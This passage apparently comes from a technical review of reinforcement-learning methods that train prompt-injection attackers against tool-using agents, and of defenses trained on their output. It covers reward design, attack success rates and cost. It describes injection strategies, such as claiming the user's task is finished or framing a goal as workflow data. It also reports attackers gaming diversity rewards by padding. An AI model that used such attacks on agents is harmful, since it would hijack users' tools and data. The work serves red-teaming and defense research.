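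Another experiment supports the claim that training matters. Chen and colleagues kept the same reward but replaced the attacker model with random search, which changes 30% of the best suffix's tokens at each step. Across all of AgentDojo, random search reached 4.84% against GPT-5-nano, while AutoInject reached 11.49%. Against GPT-4.1-nano, which is easier to attack, random search did nearly as well as AutoInject (45.03% compared with 47.97%).

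AutoInject keeps the KL penalty with a weight of 1.0, a hundred times the weight that already held back RL-Hammer. The two results probably don't conflict. AutoInject's attacker trains on only about 32 groups per pairing, so it has little time to move far from its starting point anyway, and it can improve by imitating the best suffix in its prompt. Chen and colleagues did lower the weight to 0.1 for two open 4-billion-parameter targets, to allow more exploration.

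### PISmith: more variety and heavier successes

PISmith uses one target and the success-only reward. Yin and colleagues remove the KL penalty and add two terms that depend on the mean reward r̄, the share of current rollouts that succeed. Both terms are strongest when no rollouts succeed and stay at their minimum once r̄ reaches a threshold τ, set to 0.5.

One of the terms is a bonus for entropy, to stop the attacker from settling on a single pattern too soon:

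L_entropy = −β(r̄) · H(π) if H(π) < H_cap, and 0 otherwise

β(r̄) = β_base + (β_max − β_base) · (τ − r̄) / τ if r̄ < τ, and β_base otherwise

Training minimizes the loss, so the minus sign favors higher entropy, H(π). With β_max = 0.01 and β_base = 0.001, the bonus has a weight of 0.01 when every rollout fails, 0.0055 when a quarter succeed, and 0.001 when half or more do.

The cap guards against the opposite problem, which is that an unlimited entropy bonus would push the attacker to choose words more and more at random while successes are rare. A random string of words doesn't instruct the target to do anything. Yin and colleagues set H_cap to 0.5. If they measure entropy per token in natural logarithms, as is usual, this is about the entropy of a choice between two words with probabilities of 80% and 20%. The bonus therefore applies only once the attacker has become rather predictable.

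The other term gives extra weight to rare successes:

Ã_i = γ(r̄) · A_i if rollout i succeeded, and A_i otherwise

γ(r̄) = 1 + (γ_max − 1) · (τ − r̄) / τ if r̄ < τ, and 1 otherwise

With γ_max = 5 and one success in a group of 15, γ is about 4.5, which raises the success's advantage from 3.74 to 16.7. The success then has about four and a half times as much weight as the 14 failures combined. γ falls to 2.3 with five successes and to 1 with eight.

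The weighting can only amplify successes the attacker has already found. The first one has to come from the entropy bonus or from luck.

The ablation shows this dependence clearly. Yin and colleagues trained four versions against Meta-SecAlign-8B and averaged their ASR@1 over the 13 text benchmarks:

| Version | Average ASR@1 |
|---|---|
| Full PISmith | 0.87 |
| Without the weighting | 0.57 |
| Without the entropy bonus | 0.09 |
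| Plain GRPO | 0.05 |

These terms are hardly independent, although Yin and colleagues call the two problems they address "orthogonal". The weighting appears to add 0.04 without the entropy bonus, and it adds 0.30 with the bonus.

Plain GRPO kept the KL penalty, so part of the gap between 0.05 and 0.57 may come from removing it. Removing the penalty is probably not enough by itself, since the version without the entropy bonus presumably had no penalty either and reached only 0.09. A run of plain GRPO without the penalty would show how much removing it helps. The ablation also covers only one target.

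On the text benchmarks and InjecAgent, PISmith's attacker starts with a human-made strategy. Its prompt tells it to present the injection as a recent update and to claim that the attacker's task is now a necessary step in the user's task. Training then refines the wording. Plain GRPO used the same prompt, so the prompt can't explain why PISmith did better, but it may partly explain why both terms had any successes to work with.

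Yin and colleagues first trained this attacker on 100 examples from one question-answering dataset. When they used 300 examples from three datasets, the average ASR@1 rose from 0.87 to 0.99. On AgentDojo, adding coding tasks from AgentDyn to the training set raised ASR@1 against GPT-5-nano from 0.24 to 0.52. They credit both the amount and the variety of the data, but these runs don't show how much each contributed.

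### What each method needs and costs

| | RL-Hammer | AutoInject | PISmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra model during training | A weaker target | A judge that compares suffixes | None beyond the success check |
| What the attacker model reads | The injection goal | The goal, the user's task, the best suffix so far | The goal, the user's task, details of where the injection will go |
| KL penalty | Removed | Kept | Removed |
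| Queries in training | About 99,000 to each of two targets | Up to 260 per pairing | 15,000 in the 100-example setting |
| Output of a run | An attacker for new goals | A suffix for one pairing | An attacker for new cases |

The second row of the table matters for realism. Someone who plants a hostile email usually doesn't know what the user will ask the assistant to do. RL-Hammer's attacker doesn't require this information because it writes from the injection goal alone. AutoInject and PISmith both put the user's task in the attacker's prompt, which suits a developer testing their own agent better than it suits an outside attacker.

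*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds this constraint into the score. Its attacker plants one injection that agents with different user tasks will read, and the score is the number of tasks on which it works. This also eases the sparse-reward problem a little, because a count can rank two candidates that would tie under a yes-or-no score. A language model writes each new candidate after studying a leaderboard of earlier ones, without any weights being trained. Ma and colleagues argue that this is much cheaper than fine-tuning an attacker.

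RL-Hammer needs the most training queries of the three. It tries each of its 99,200 injections on two targets, for about 198,000 queries. Half go to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model that the attacker can run locally, and the other half go to the defended target. Wen and colleagues suggest using local models to pick out promising injections first, so that fewer queries go to the defended target.

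Training PISmith takes 15,000 queries, with 15 injections for each of 100 examples in each of 10 passes through the data. Yin and colleagues also count the queries used in testing, where 10 injections for each of 1,700 cases add 17,000, for a total of 32,000. The search methods TAP and PAIR used 82,110 and 74,460 queries on the same cases. TAP used about 48 queries per case, so PISmith needs fewer queries than TAP only after roughly 390 cases.

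AutoInject, by contrast, needs few queries for a single pairing, at most 260, but the total grows with the number of pairings. Training on 58 pairings could take as many queries as PISmith's whole training run, and 382 could take as many as RL-Hammer sends to its robust target. All 949 AgentDojo pairings could take up to about 247,000, although training on a pairing stops early if a suffix achieves both the attacker's goal and the user's. Chen and colleagues report that using up the budget for one pairing takes about an hour and a half on one older graphics card, mostly spent waiting for the target to respond. At that rate, running all 949 pairings one after another would take 59 days.

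These query counts use different units. On InjecAgent's direct-harm cases and the text benchmarks, a query is one reply from the target, but on AgentDojo it is a complete agent run, which can involve many tool calls and a model call for each. Each of AutoInject's 260 queries therefore takes more computation than one of RL-Hammer's on InjecAgent.

### Testing the papers' criticisms of each other

An attacker using RL-Hammer can run the weaker model, Llama, on its own copy of the task and tools, without changing anything in the victim's system. Chen and colleagues therefore overstate the requirement when they object that RL-Hammer puts a weaker model into the target environment, which an attacker can rarely access. The attacker does need the copy, and a stranger may not know which tools a private agent has. But AutoInject has to query the agent itself and observe whether each attack worked,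 so it isn't much better suited to someone with no access.

Chen and colleagues also compare how many queries the two methods need. They trained RL-Hammer on 114 banking tasks with 3,900 queries and AutoInject with at most 260 queries per suffix, then tried the attacks on other models. AutoInject did at least as well as RL-Hammer on most of them. However, RL-Hammer got only about 34 queries per task, while Wen and colleagues allowed 320 injections per goal. The 260-query figure also favors AutoInject, because Chen and colleagues took its suffixes from the five pairings where the attack had worked best and didn't count the queries used on the other pairings.

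Yin and colleagues criticize RL-Hammer for using two targets, which doubles the number of training queries. In their comparison, RL-Hammer used 30,000 queries and PISmith used 15,000. Both methods sent 15,000 queries to the defended model, and RL-Hammer sent its other 15,000 to Llama. The extra queries add computation, but they matter less to someone who pays for a commercial target or worries that the provider will ban the account.

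Their more interesting criticism is that the easy and defended targets may give the attacker conflicting signals, which they say could explain why RL-Hammer averaged an ASR@1 of only 0.48 on the 13 text benchmarks against Meta-SecAlign-8B, well below PISmith. But with the same two targets, RL-Hammer reached 0.98 on InjecAgent, close to PISmith's 0.99. If the models themselves were in conflict, RL-Hammer should have had trouble there too.

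The text results suggest a different explanation. On the question-answering task that both attackers trained on, RL-Hammer scored 0.78 and PISmith 0.94. The gap was far wider on some unfamiliar tasks. On questions about long documents, where the user asks for only the answer, RL-Hammer scored 0.01 and PISmith 0.61. So RL-Hammer seems to have learned a narrower attack. It may also have needed more training, because Yin and colleagues ran it with their own attacker model and prompt and 100 examples, which gave it about 15,000 injections instead of the original 99,200. The comparison is good evidence that PISmith gets more out of limited training, but weaker evidence against training on two targets.

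Other researchers have since used both recipes to test defenses. *Heads of Security* (2026) trains RL-Hammer attackers on the same 310 InjecAgent cases, with a main target and an easier one, and averages its adaptive attack results over five runs. *SecOPD* (2026) follows PISmith's 100-example recipe and trains a separate attacker for each defense. *PIPETTE* (2026) describes RL-Hammer and PISmith as the state of the art in this kind of red-teaming. Defenders also use such red-teaming to generate injections for training.

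### Choosing the next target

Neither recipe works if the attacker never succeeds, as happened against GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin and colleagues train the attacker against an easier model and then a harder one, an approach that had failed for Wen and colleagues. They change only the target, keeping PISmith's update, the training tasks and the attacker's prompt the same.

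They add a way to choose each next target. After a stage of training, they freeze the attacker and measure its success rate against each candidate on the training data. They then pick the most robust candidate that the attacker can beat at least occasionally. The share of informative groups at the start of a stage has to exceed some minimum, but instead of calculating that share with the formula, they check only that the success rate is above zero, which takes less computation. If the attacker can't beat any candidate, the procedure stops.

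The results on AgentDyn show how much the choice matters:

| Training sequence | Tested on | ASR@1 | ASR@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, then GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-5.6-Luna | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5-nano, then GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-5.6-Luna | 66.3% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5-nano, then GPT-5.6-Terra | GPT-5.6-Terra | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, then GPT-5.6-Luna, then GPT-5.6-Terra | GPT-5.6-Terra | 18.3% | 45.0% |

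This helps explain the earlier failure. The step from a small Llama model to GPT-4o was probably too large, as was the step from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.6-Luna here. Even a nonzero success rate may not be enough. The attacker that went straight from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5.6-Terra had some successes by the end of training but still failed more than 99% of the time.

The experiment doesn't show that training on targets in sequence is better than training on them together. The RL-Hammer attackers in the comparison used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as their easy target, which is much further from GPT-5.6-Luna than GPT-5-nano is. A fairer test would pair GPT-5-nano with GPT-5.6-Luna in RL-Hammer's joint reward, much as Wen and colleagues did with GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.

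Each stage is a full training run, so the sequence takes more compute than a single run of PISmith, but the resulting attacker can be reused as a starting point for training against another model. Yin and colleagues trained the attacker from the longest sequence further against Meta's Muse-Spark-1.2, which raised the attacker's ASR@10 against that model from 35.5% to 82.3%.

Self-play might produce a similar progression without anyone choosing the targets, because the defender improves as the attacker learns. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained this way. Its reward still depends on success, which programmatic checks determine, and the attack must also stay within the exercise's limits on what an attacker may edit.

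## Whether trained attackers find new attacks or reword one

An attacker model that gets a reward of 1 for every success gets the same reward for repeating an old attack as for finding a new one. Suppose it has learned two patterns, one that works on 90% of injection goals and another that works on 70%. If it uses the better pattern for a share q of its injections, whatever the goal, and the other pattern for the rest, its average reward is 0.7 + 0.2q. This is highest at q = 1, so training pushes the model to stop using the other pattern.

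The attacker could succeed more often by matching the pattern to the goal, if the weaker pattern works on the 10% of goals where the better one fails. To learn this, it has to sample the weaker pattern on one of those goals, but training on the other goals makes that pattern rarer. Once the weaker pattern makes up 1% of the attacker's output, only 7.7% of groups of eight contain it. This narrowing is harder to notice than entropy collapse under sparse reward, which shows up as a low success rate, because the attacker's success rate rises as it narrows.

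Wen and colleagues found that RL-Hammer tended to settle on a single pattern for every goal. One attacker left the goal unchanged and put the same polite sentences before and after it. They point out that anyone could then paste new goals between those sentences without using the attacker model.

In another run, the attacker adopted a commanding tone and told the target to abandon its original task. Wen and colleagues found that changing the random seed, which sets the random choices made in training, can change the pattern an attacker settles on. A developer could therefore train several attackers with different seeds and pool their attacks, but five full runs of RL-Hammer would take nearly a million queries. The evidence consists of examples rather than a count, so it's unclear how many different patterns five runs would yield. Even AutoInject, which trains separately on each pairing of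 task and goal, produces suffixes with a recurring token pattern.

### Breaking a defense and training one

One pattern that nearly always works is ideal for someone breaking into an agent, and enough for a tester who only wants to refute a claim of robustness. On a jailbreak benchmark, Wen and colleagues compared RL-Hammer with Jailbreak-R1, an attacker that other researchers had trained to produce diverse attacks. Against GPT-4o, Jailbreak-R1 succeeded in 10% of cases with one attempt and 47% with up to ten, while RL-Hammer succeeded in 99%. This doesn't show that variety lowers success, because the methods also differ in other ways, but RL-Hammer clearly succeeded without it.

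A developer who wants to train a defense needs varied attacks. Developers usually collect injections that worked and retrain the target model to ignore them. If thousands of these injections state that the user's task is already finished, the target may learn to ignore that statement but still obey an injection written as a to-do list item. Testing the retrained target on the old attacks would then give a success rate near zero and make the target look safer than it is. *PIPETTE* cites earlier work on jailbreaks in which resistance to unfamiliar attacks depended on the variety of the training attacks as well as their number.

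Buyers of AI agents face the same problem. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) suggests that when a vendor reports testing against thousands of successful attacks, wondering how many were really the same attack is fair.

### Varied goals and varied styles

Before RL-Hammer, OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) reported that automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new attacks that didn't work. It also summarized the method of Beutel and colleagues, who treated variety of goals and variety of style as separate problems.

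A language model invented the goals, so their range didn't depend on how much the attacker explored. Each goal also had its own reward, which the attacker couldn't earn by eliciting an easier kind of bad answer.

Even when its goals differ, an attacker can wrap each one in the same sentences, as RL-Hammer later did. Beutel and colleagues therefore trained the attacker over several steps and gave it an extra reward when an attempt differed in style from earlier ones. They compared style because attacks with different goals already differ in content, so comparing whole texts would reward the attacker for variety that came from the goal generator.

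Training still rewarded success, so an attack had to be both new and effective to get the highest reward. But the approach needs a way to measure how much attacks really differ in method. A year later, experiments by Wen and colleagues showed how hard such a measure is to find.

### Four similarity measures and how the attacker beat them

Wen and colleagues added a diversity reward to RL-Hammer and tried four ways of measuring similarity. BLEU counts word sequences that two texts share, while BERTScore matches their words by meaning in context. The embedding measure converts each whole text into a vector and compares the vectors. The fourth was a judgment by GPT-4o-mini. In the table, lower scores mean more varied injections, and the first row gives the scores for the goals without any attack text.

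| Diversity reward | BLEU | BERTScore | Embedding | Judge | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare goals, no attacker | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 31% |
| None | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 100% |
| BLEU | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 100% |
| BERTScore | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 98% |
| Embedding | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 99% |
| Judge | 0.32 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 98% |
| BLEU and embedding | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 97% |

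Each reward greatly improved the diversity score it was based on, and the attack success rate (ASR) stayed between 97% and 100%. But when Wen and colleagues read the injections, they found that the attacker was still using the same attack. With the BLEU reward, it changed words and capitalization. With the embedding reward, it opened each injection with an irrelevant question, such as what people in ancient civilizations wore to bed, and then added the usual text.

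The scores show signs of this. With the BLEU reward, word overlap almost disappeared, but embedding similarity between injections rose from 0.65 to 0.72. With the combined reward, embedding similarity fell to 0.18, below the 0.27 for the goals alone. Injections that share an attack pattern should be more alike than their goals, so a score this low suggests that padding was reducing the measured similarity.

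Using a language model as judge didn't solve the problem. The judge gave the injections from the embedding run a similarity score of 0.01, even though they all repeated the same attack with irrelevant questions in front of it. A researcher who didn't read the injections would have taken that score as a success.

Padding is an easy way to earn both rewards. A new technique might fail and earn no success reward, but adding an irrelevant question before a working attack is fairly safe. All the measures compare whole injections, so they count the question as much as the part that hijacks the target. The target in this experiment was probably Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, since the 31% and 100% in the table match Wen and colleagues' main results for that model. Padding might lower ASR more against a defended target than against an undefended one like this.

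### What ten attempts say about variety

ASR@1 and ASR@10 together give a rough check on how much an attacker's attempts differ. Against GPT-5-nano on AgentDojo, Yin and colleagues report an ASR@1 of 0.24 and an ASR@10 of 0.38 for PISmith. If every attempt had an independent 24% chance, the probability of at least one success in ten would be

1 − (1 − 0.24)^10 ≈ 0.94

The measured 0.38 is far lower, so the successes are concentrated on certain cases. At least one of the ten attempts worked in 38% of cases, and in those cases an average of 6.3 worked (0.24 / 0.38 = 0.63).

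Either near-identical attempts or uneven difficulty could explain this, as with plain GRPO's scores against Meta-SecAlign-8B, and the two rates aren't enough to tell which. Even ten quite different injections would all fail if the agent never reached the poisoned email, or if the injection goal needed a tool call that GPT-5-nano couldn't get right.

Narrow training may also have contributed. Yin and colleagues trained this attacker only on AgentDojo's workspace tasks and tested it on the full benchmark. Adding AgentDyn's coding tasks to the training raised ASR@10 to 0.75. The new attacker therefore broke at least 60% of the cases that had resisted all ten of the old one's attempts, so most of those cases were possible to break. Its attempts may not have been more varied, though. Its ASR@1 was 0.52, and if every attempt had independently had that chance of success in every case, ten attempts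 would almost always have been enough, but a quarter of the cases resisted all ten.

The gap disappeared when PISmith attacked Meta-SecAlign-8B on questions about long documents. Its ASR@1 was 0.61 and its ASR@10 was 0.99, about what ten independent attempts would give. Proving variety still requires comparing the attacks themselves, because a single injection tried ten times on a target with some randomness in its replies could produce the same numbers.

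### A larger collection and a weaker defense

*PIPETTE*, published in November 2026 by researchers in Canada, China and Sweden, tests whether a more successful attacker yields a better defense. The researchers ran RL-Hammer and PISmith against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 pairings of a user task and an injection goal from AgentDyn. They kept every injection that worked during training. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the pairings at least once and produced 7,132 successful injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282.

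They then retrained one copy of the model on each collection with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when it completed the user's task without carrying out the injection goal. They tested the copies on 40 AgentDojo cases with three attacks that were absent from training: TAP, genetic search, and ChatInject, a fixed attack that imitates the markers separating roles in a chat. The strongest attack hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 19 of the 40 cases, compared with 11 for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

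The researchers repeated the comparison with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to copy actions it took when no injection was present. They also tested a collection from their own attacker, PIPETTE-Red. The table shows in how many of the 40 cases the strongest attack succeeded.

| Retrained model | RL-Hammer's collection | PISmith's collection | PIPETTE-Red's collection |
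|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 6 | 8 | 2 |

The evidence that PISmith's collection is worse than RL-Hammer's is fairly weak. The gap between 19 and 11 is about 1.9 standard errors if the two sets of results are independent. PISmith's collection also did worse in two of the other three comparisons, but only by one or two cases, and if each comparison were a coin flip, at least three of the four would go that way 31% of the time. The evidence better supports the more modest claim that a high ASR in training doesn't guarantee a stronger defense. On Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke twice as many pairings and supplied two-thirds more injections, with no clear benefit to the retrained model.

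Retraining also made the models less useful. Before retraining, Qwen3-4B completed 61.9% of AgentDojo's tasks when not under attack. After reinforcement learning, the copy trained on PISmith's collection completed 60.8% and the RL-Hammer copy completed 54.6%. A model that fails more of the user's tasks may also fail more of the attacker's, so lost ability could account for part of the gap between 19 and 11. The supervised Llama models are a more extreme case, as they resisted most attacks but completed only about 16% of the user's tasks, down from 40%.

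### Rewarding a new technique

*PIPETTE* attributes the weak defenses partly to repeated techniques. PISmith's entropy bonus encourages variety only in word choice, and it weakens when the attacker finds an attack that works. RL-Hammer's optional diversity rewards compare whole texts. An attacker can earn the bonus or the diversity rewards without changing how it hijacks the target.

PIPETTE-Red instead tries to compare techniques. A small language model reads each successful injection and writes a short explanation of how it redirects the agent, leaving out details such as account numbers. An embedding model turns the explanations into vectors, and a method called sparse dictionary learning looks for a small set of building blocks that can reconstruct them. If X holds the explanation vectors, D the building blocks and Γ the amount of each block in each explanation, it minimizes

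½ ‖X − DΓ‖² + α ‖Γ‖₁

The first term measures reconstruction error. The second penalizes large or numerous weights, so each explanation uses only a few of the 32 blocks. One block the researchers describe is to pretend the current task is complete and then reset the agent's instructions. Another is to present the injection goal as ordinary workflow data.

When a new injection succeeds, a larger language model sees the five blocks that best match it and rates how fully they explain the attack. The rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is called the explainability score (ES). The attacker's extra reward is

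r_cov = 1 − ES if the injection succeeds, and 0 otherwise

An injection is rewarded for being unusual only if it succeeds. Every 25 training steps, the code rebuilds the dictionary of techniques, keeping the old ones and adding new ones, so the attacker can't collect the reward indefinitely for one discovery or collect it again by returning to an old technique later.

The training code computes separate advantages for success and novelty, then adds them with weights of 1 and 0.5. Training therefore still reinforces a repeated technique when successes are rare, but moves away from it when every injection succeeds. Suppose two injections in a group of six succeed, one with a familiar technique and one with a new one. The new one gets a combined advantage of about +2.5, the familiar one +1.2 and each failure −0.9. If all six succeed and just one is new, they differ only in novelty, so the new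 injection gets +1.1 and the others −0.2.

The method's weakness is that a small difference in reward can count as much as a large one, as with RL-Hammer's formatting bonus. If all six injections use a familiar technique and the grader mistakenly scores one 0.75 instead of 1, that injection gets the same +1.1 as a new technique. PIPETTE-Red also separately rewards correct format, but the researchers fine-tuned the attacker on the format beforehand, so most groups should contain little difference in format for it to learn from. This may be how the method avoids RL-Hammer's earlier trouble.

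To check whether the collections kept gaining new techniques, the researchers built dictionaries from each attacker's successes over time and measured how well they explained ChatInject's attacks. RL-Hammer's score leveled off near 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-3.1-8B. PISmith's score stayed flat or gradually fell after the first 50 steps, while PIPETTE-Red's reached about 0.60 and 0.77 on the two models, respectively.

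These scores are at best weak evidence of real variety. A collection can't lose techniques as it grows, so a falling score means the measure also depends on how often each technique appears. PIPETTE-Red trained on the same kind of score, and the researchers haven't checked the grader against human judgments. RL-Hammer's results with diversity rewards are another reason to doubt a good score on a measure related to the training reward.

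The retrained models provide a better test, because AgentDojo's code decides whether an attack on them succeeded. PIPETTE-Red's collection led to the fewest hijacked cases in all four comparisons, with 15 out of 160 in total, against 33 for RL-Hammer's and 43 for PISmith's. The novelty reward may not explain the whole difference, though. PIPETTE-Red trained on 12 pairings per step with six injections each, while the other attackers trained on four pairings with 16 or 32 injections each. Its collection was also the largest on both models. Running PIPETTE-Red without the novelty reward would show how much that reward contributes.

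### The hardened agents

The full method adds a new way to train the defender. A judge rewards the defender for checking in its reasoning, before each action, whether the latest tool output contains an instruction and whether its planned tool calls serve the user's task. Training also scores each word the defender writes by how much more likely it would be if the defender had been told to ignore the injection rather than follow it. These scores can distinguish a defender that obeyed the attacker from one that gave up, although both receive zero reward for the outcome.

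*PIPETTE* reports these success rates for searches of up to about 250 attempts per case:

| Model and defense | TAP | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, undefended | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Meta-SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PIPETTE | 0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, undefended | 40% | 70% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SecOPD | 15% | 30% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, built-in instruction hierarchy | 50% | 92.5% |
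| GPT-OSS-20B, PIPETTE | 5% | 10% |

The improvement is largest on the two bigger models. On Llama-3.1-8B, Meta-SecAlign and PIPETTE differ by only four cases out of 40 under genetic search. Fixed attacks on AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against the hardened Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, and 2.2% of the time against GPT-OSS-20B.

The agents achieved this while still completing user tasks. Without an attack, the hardened Qwen3-4B completed 63 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, three more than the original model, and the hardened Qwen3.6-27B completed 90, one fewer than its original. But under the search attacks, Qwen3.6-27B's utility fell from 97.5% to between 87.5% and 90%.

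The 40 cases don't represent AgentDojo as a whole. The researchers chose cases where fixed attacks had already succeeded against the undefended Qwen3-4B, to focus a resource-intensive test on known weak points. Some of the training data also resembles the test. AgentDyn extends AgentDojo, and although the individual tasks differ, both use email and banking tools and have some similar injection goals.

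More seriously, the researchers didn't train an attacker against the hardened agents. TAP and genetic search used a 4-billion-parameter model with standard prompts that contained nothing specific to PIPETTE. Resistance to search may be weak evidence of resistance to a trained attacker. Yin and colleagues measured an average ASR@1 of 0.11 for TAP and 0.87 for PISmith against Meta-SecAlign-8B on the 13 text benchmarks.

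PIPETTE also makes only one pass, attacking the original model and then retraining it, so it can't find weaknesses that the retraining creates. The researchers suspect that a second round would give the attacker too few successes to learn from, the same sparse-reward problem as before. Starting the second round with the attacker trained in the first might help, as might self-play.

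## Benchmark attacks on models fine-tuned to resist injection

PIPETTE tested its hardened agents only against search attacks that had not been trained on them beforehand. Training an attacker against the defended model itself is a tougher test. The usual targets are Meta-SecAlign, whose weights are public, and commercial models trained to ignore injected instructions, such as GPT-4o-mini.

Outsiders can't measure how much injection training contributes to a commercial model's resistance, because they have no version without it. They can compare Meta-SecAlign-70B with Llama 3.3 70B, the model it was fine-tuned from. Nasr and colleagues ran the same two attacks on both models, using 80 AgentDojo cases. A fixed template succeeded 35% of the time against the original and 5% against the fine-tuned version. Their adaptive genetic search, which could try up to 800 injections per case, succeeded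 100% of the time against the original and 96% against the fine-tuned version. Fine-tuning did slow the search, raising the median number of queries before the first success from 14 to 37.

### RL-Hammer on InjecAgent

Wen and colleagues tested RL-Hammer on 100 InjecAgent cases held out from training. They trained a separate attacker against each target model together with the easy-to-attack Llama model.

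The table compares RL-Hammer with three simpler attacks. The bare goal attack inserts the attacker's instruction unchanged, and the override phrase attack adds stock wording to that instruction. The untrained attacker is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before reinforcement learning.

| Target | Bare goal | Override phrase | Untrained attacker | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (no defense) | 31% | 46% | 25% | 100% |
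| Meta-SecAlign-8B | 0% | 3% | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 3% | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1% | 5% | 1% | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2% | 1% | 3% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 77% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 72% |

The untrained attacker did about as well as the bare goal, so nearly all of RL-Hammer's success against the defended models came from training. Wen and colleagues write that it reached at least 80% on every target, but their table lists 77% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 72% for GPT-5. With only 100 cases, the 95% interval for GPT-5 is about 62% to 80%.

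GCG, which needs the target's weights, had a 21% success rate on Meta-SecAlign-8B. That is well above the templates but far below RL-Hammer, which used only the target's replies. On the undefended Llama model, GCG succeeded only 32% of the time, while the bare goal succeeded 31% of the time. A low GCG score may therefore have more to do with the weakness of the attack than with the model's defenses.

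The test cases were probably less new than "held out" suggests. InjecAgent reuses each attacker instruction with 17 different user requests. If Wen and colleagues split the cases at random, almost every instruction in the test set also appeared in training with a different request. RL-Hammer's attacker takes only the injection goal as input, so it would have trained on almost all the inputs used in the test. This matters less for an attacker that wraps every goal in the same sentences, since the wrapper doesn't depend on the goal. Even so, the 98% is stronger evidence about goals seen in training than about new ones.

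### RL-Hammer on AgentDojo

On AgentDojo, Wen and colleagues again used 100 cases for testing. RL-Hammer succeeded in 51% of cases against GPT-4o and 26% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best template, which tells the agent which tools to call, succeeded in 21% of cases against GPT-4o and 12% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

When the user appeared to ask for these goals, GPT-4o carried out only 63% of them and Claude only 40%. RL-Hammer therefore achieved about four-fifths of the possible successes against GPT-4o and about two-thirds against Claude. This limit also explains much of the drop from 98% on InjecAgent to 51% on AgentDojo.

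The ceiling is approximate. An injection might succeed where the plain request failed by spelling out a step that the request leaves to the agent. The agents may also have refused some goals they could carry out.

### Trained attackers against search

Yin and colleagues compared PISmith with RL-Hammer and three search methods on their 13 text benchmarks, with Meta-SecAlign-8B as the target. The most successful search method, Strategy, comes from a test platform that some of the same researchers built. Strategy rewrites an injection using a library of techniques, such as claiming authority or splitting the instruction into fragments, and revises it based on the defense's response.

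PISmith averaged an ASR@1 of 0.87 and RL-Hammer 0.48, both well above the search methods, which ranged from 0.11 for TAP to 0.21 for Strategy. With ten attempts, PISmith succeeded on nearly every case and RL-Hammer on 70%. The search methods had the advantage of being able to query the target repeatedly about each test case before choosing an injection, whereas PISmith wrote its injections without that feedback.

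Trained attackers don't always beat search-based ones, though. On Qasper, a set of questions about research papers, Strategy had an ASR@1 of 0.24 and RL-Hammer had 0.10. PISmith reached 0.69 on Qasper, and its lowest score across the 13 benchmarks was 0.61.

Search was much more competitive on some of the commercial models. Yin and colleagues also ran all the attacks on InjecAgent, using the same split of cases as Wen and colleagues. The rates below are for a single attempt.

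| Target | Best template | Best search method | RL-Hammer | PISmith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 2% | 65% | 95% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3% | 40% | 94% | 99% |
| GPT-5-nano | 0% | 18% | 86% | 95% |
| Meta-SecAlign-8B | 1% | 4% | 98% | 99% |

Meta-SecAlign-8B appeared to be the safest of the four models when tested with search, but it was the least safe against RL-Hammer. One possible reason is that SecAlign's training data contains simple injected instructions, which may teach a model to resist the sort of text that search methods start from. Testing only with a weak attack can give the wrong ranking of defenses, as well as a wrong estimate of how strong each one is.

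### AutoInject and PISmith on AgentDojo

The table below compares AutoInject and PISmith on AgentDojo. Chen and colleagues measured the first three attacks on 949 cases. Yin and colleagues probably used the same cases, since all 18 template results that appear in both papers agree after rounding. A dash marks a target that Yin and colleagues didn't test.

| Target | Best template | Random search | AutoInject | PISmith, ASR@1 | PISmith, ASR@10 |
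|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 34% | 58% | – | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23% | 46% | 50% | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 20% | 45% | 48% | 64% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8% | 34% | 40% | – | – |
| GPT-5-nano | 2% | 5% | 11% | 24% | 38% |

AutoInject beats the templates on every model, but it gets up to 260 tries at each case, while a template gets one. Random search with the same budget and reward closed most of the gap on GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-nano, so most of AutoInject's lead on those two models comes from trying many suffixes and keeping the best. Training made a bigger difference on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but that comparison needs some caution. Chen and colleagues report exactly 34.04% for random search on both Gemini models, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

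PISmith did better with one attempt than AutoInject did with 260, but this doesn't show that its training method is better. Its attacker is a larger model and writes the whole injection instead of a short suffix. The attacker had also trained on AgentDojo's workspace tasks, which make up 560 of the 949 cases.

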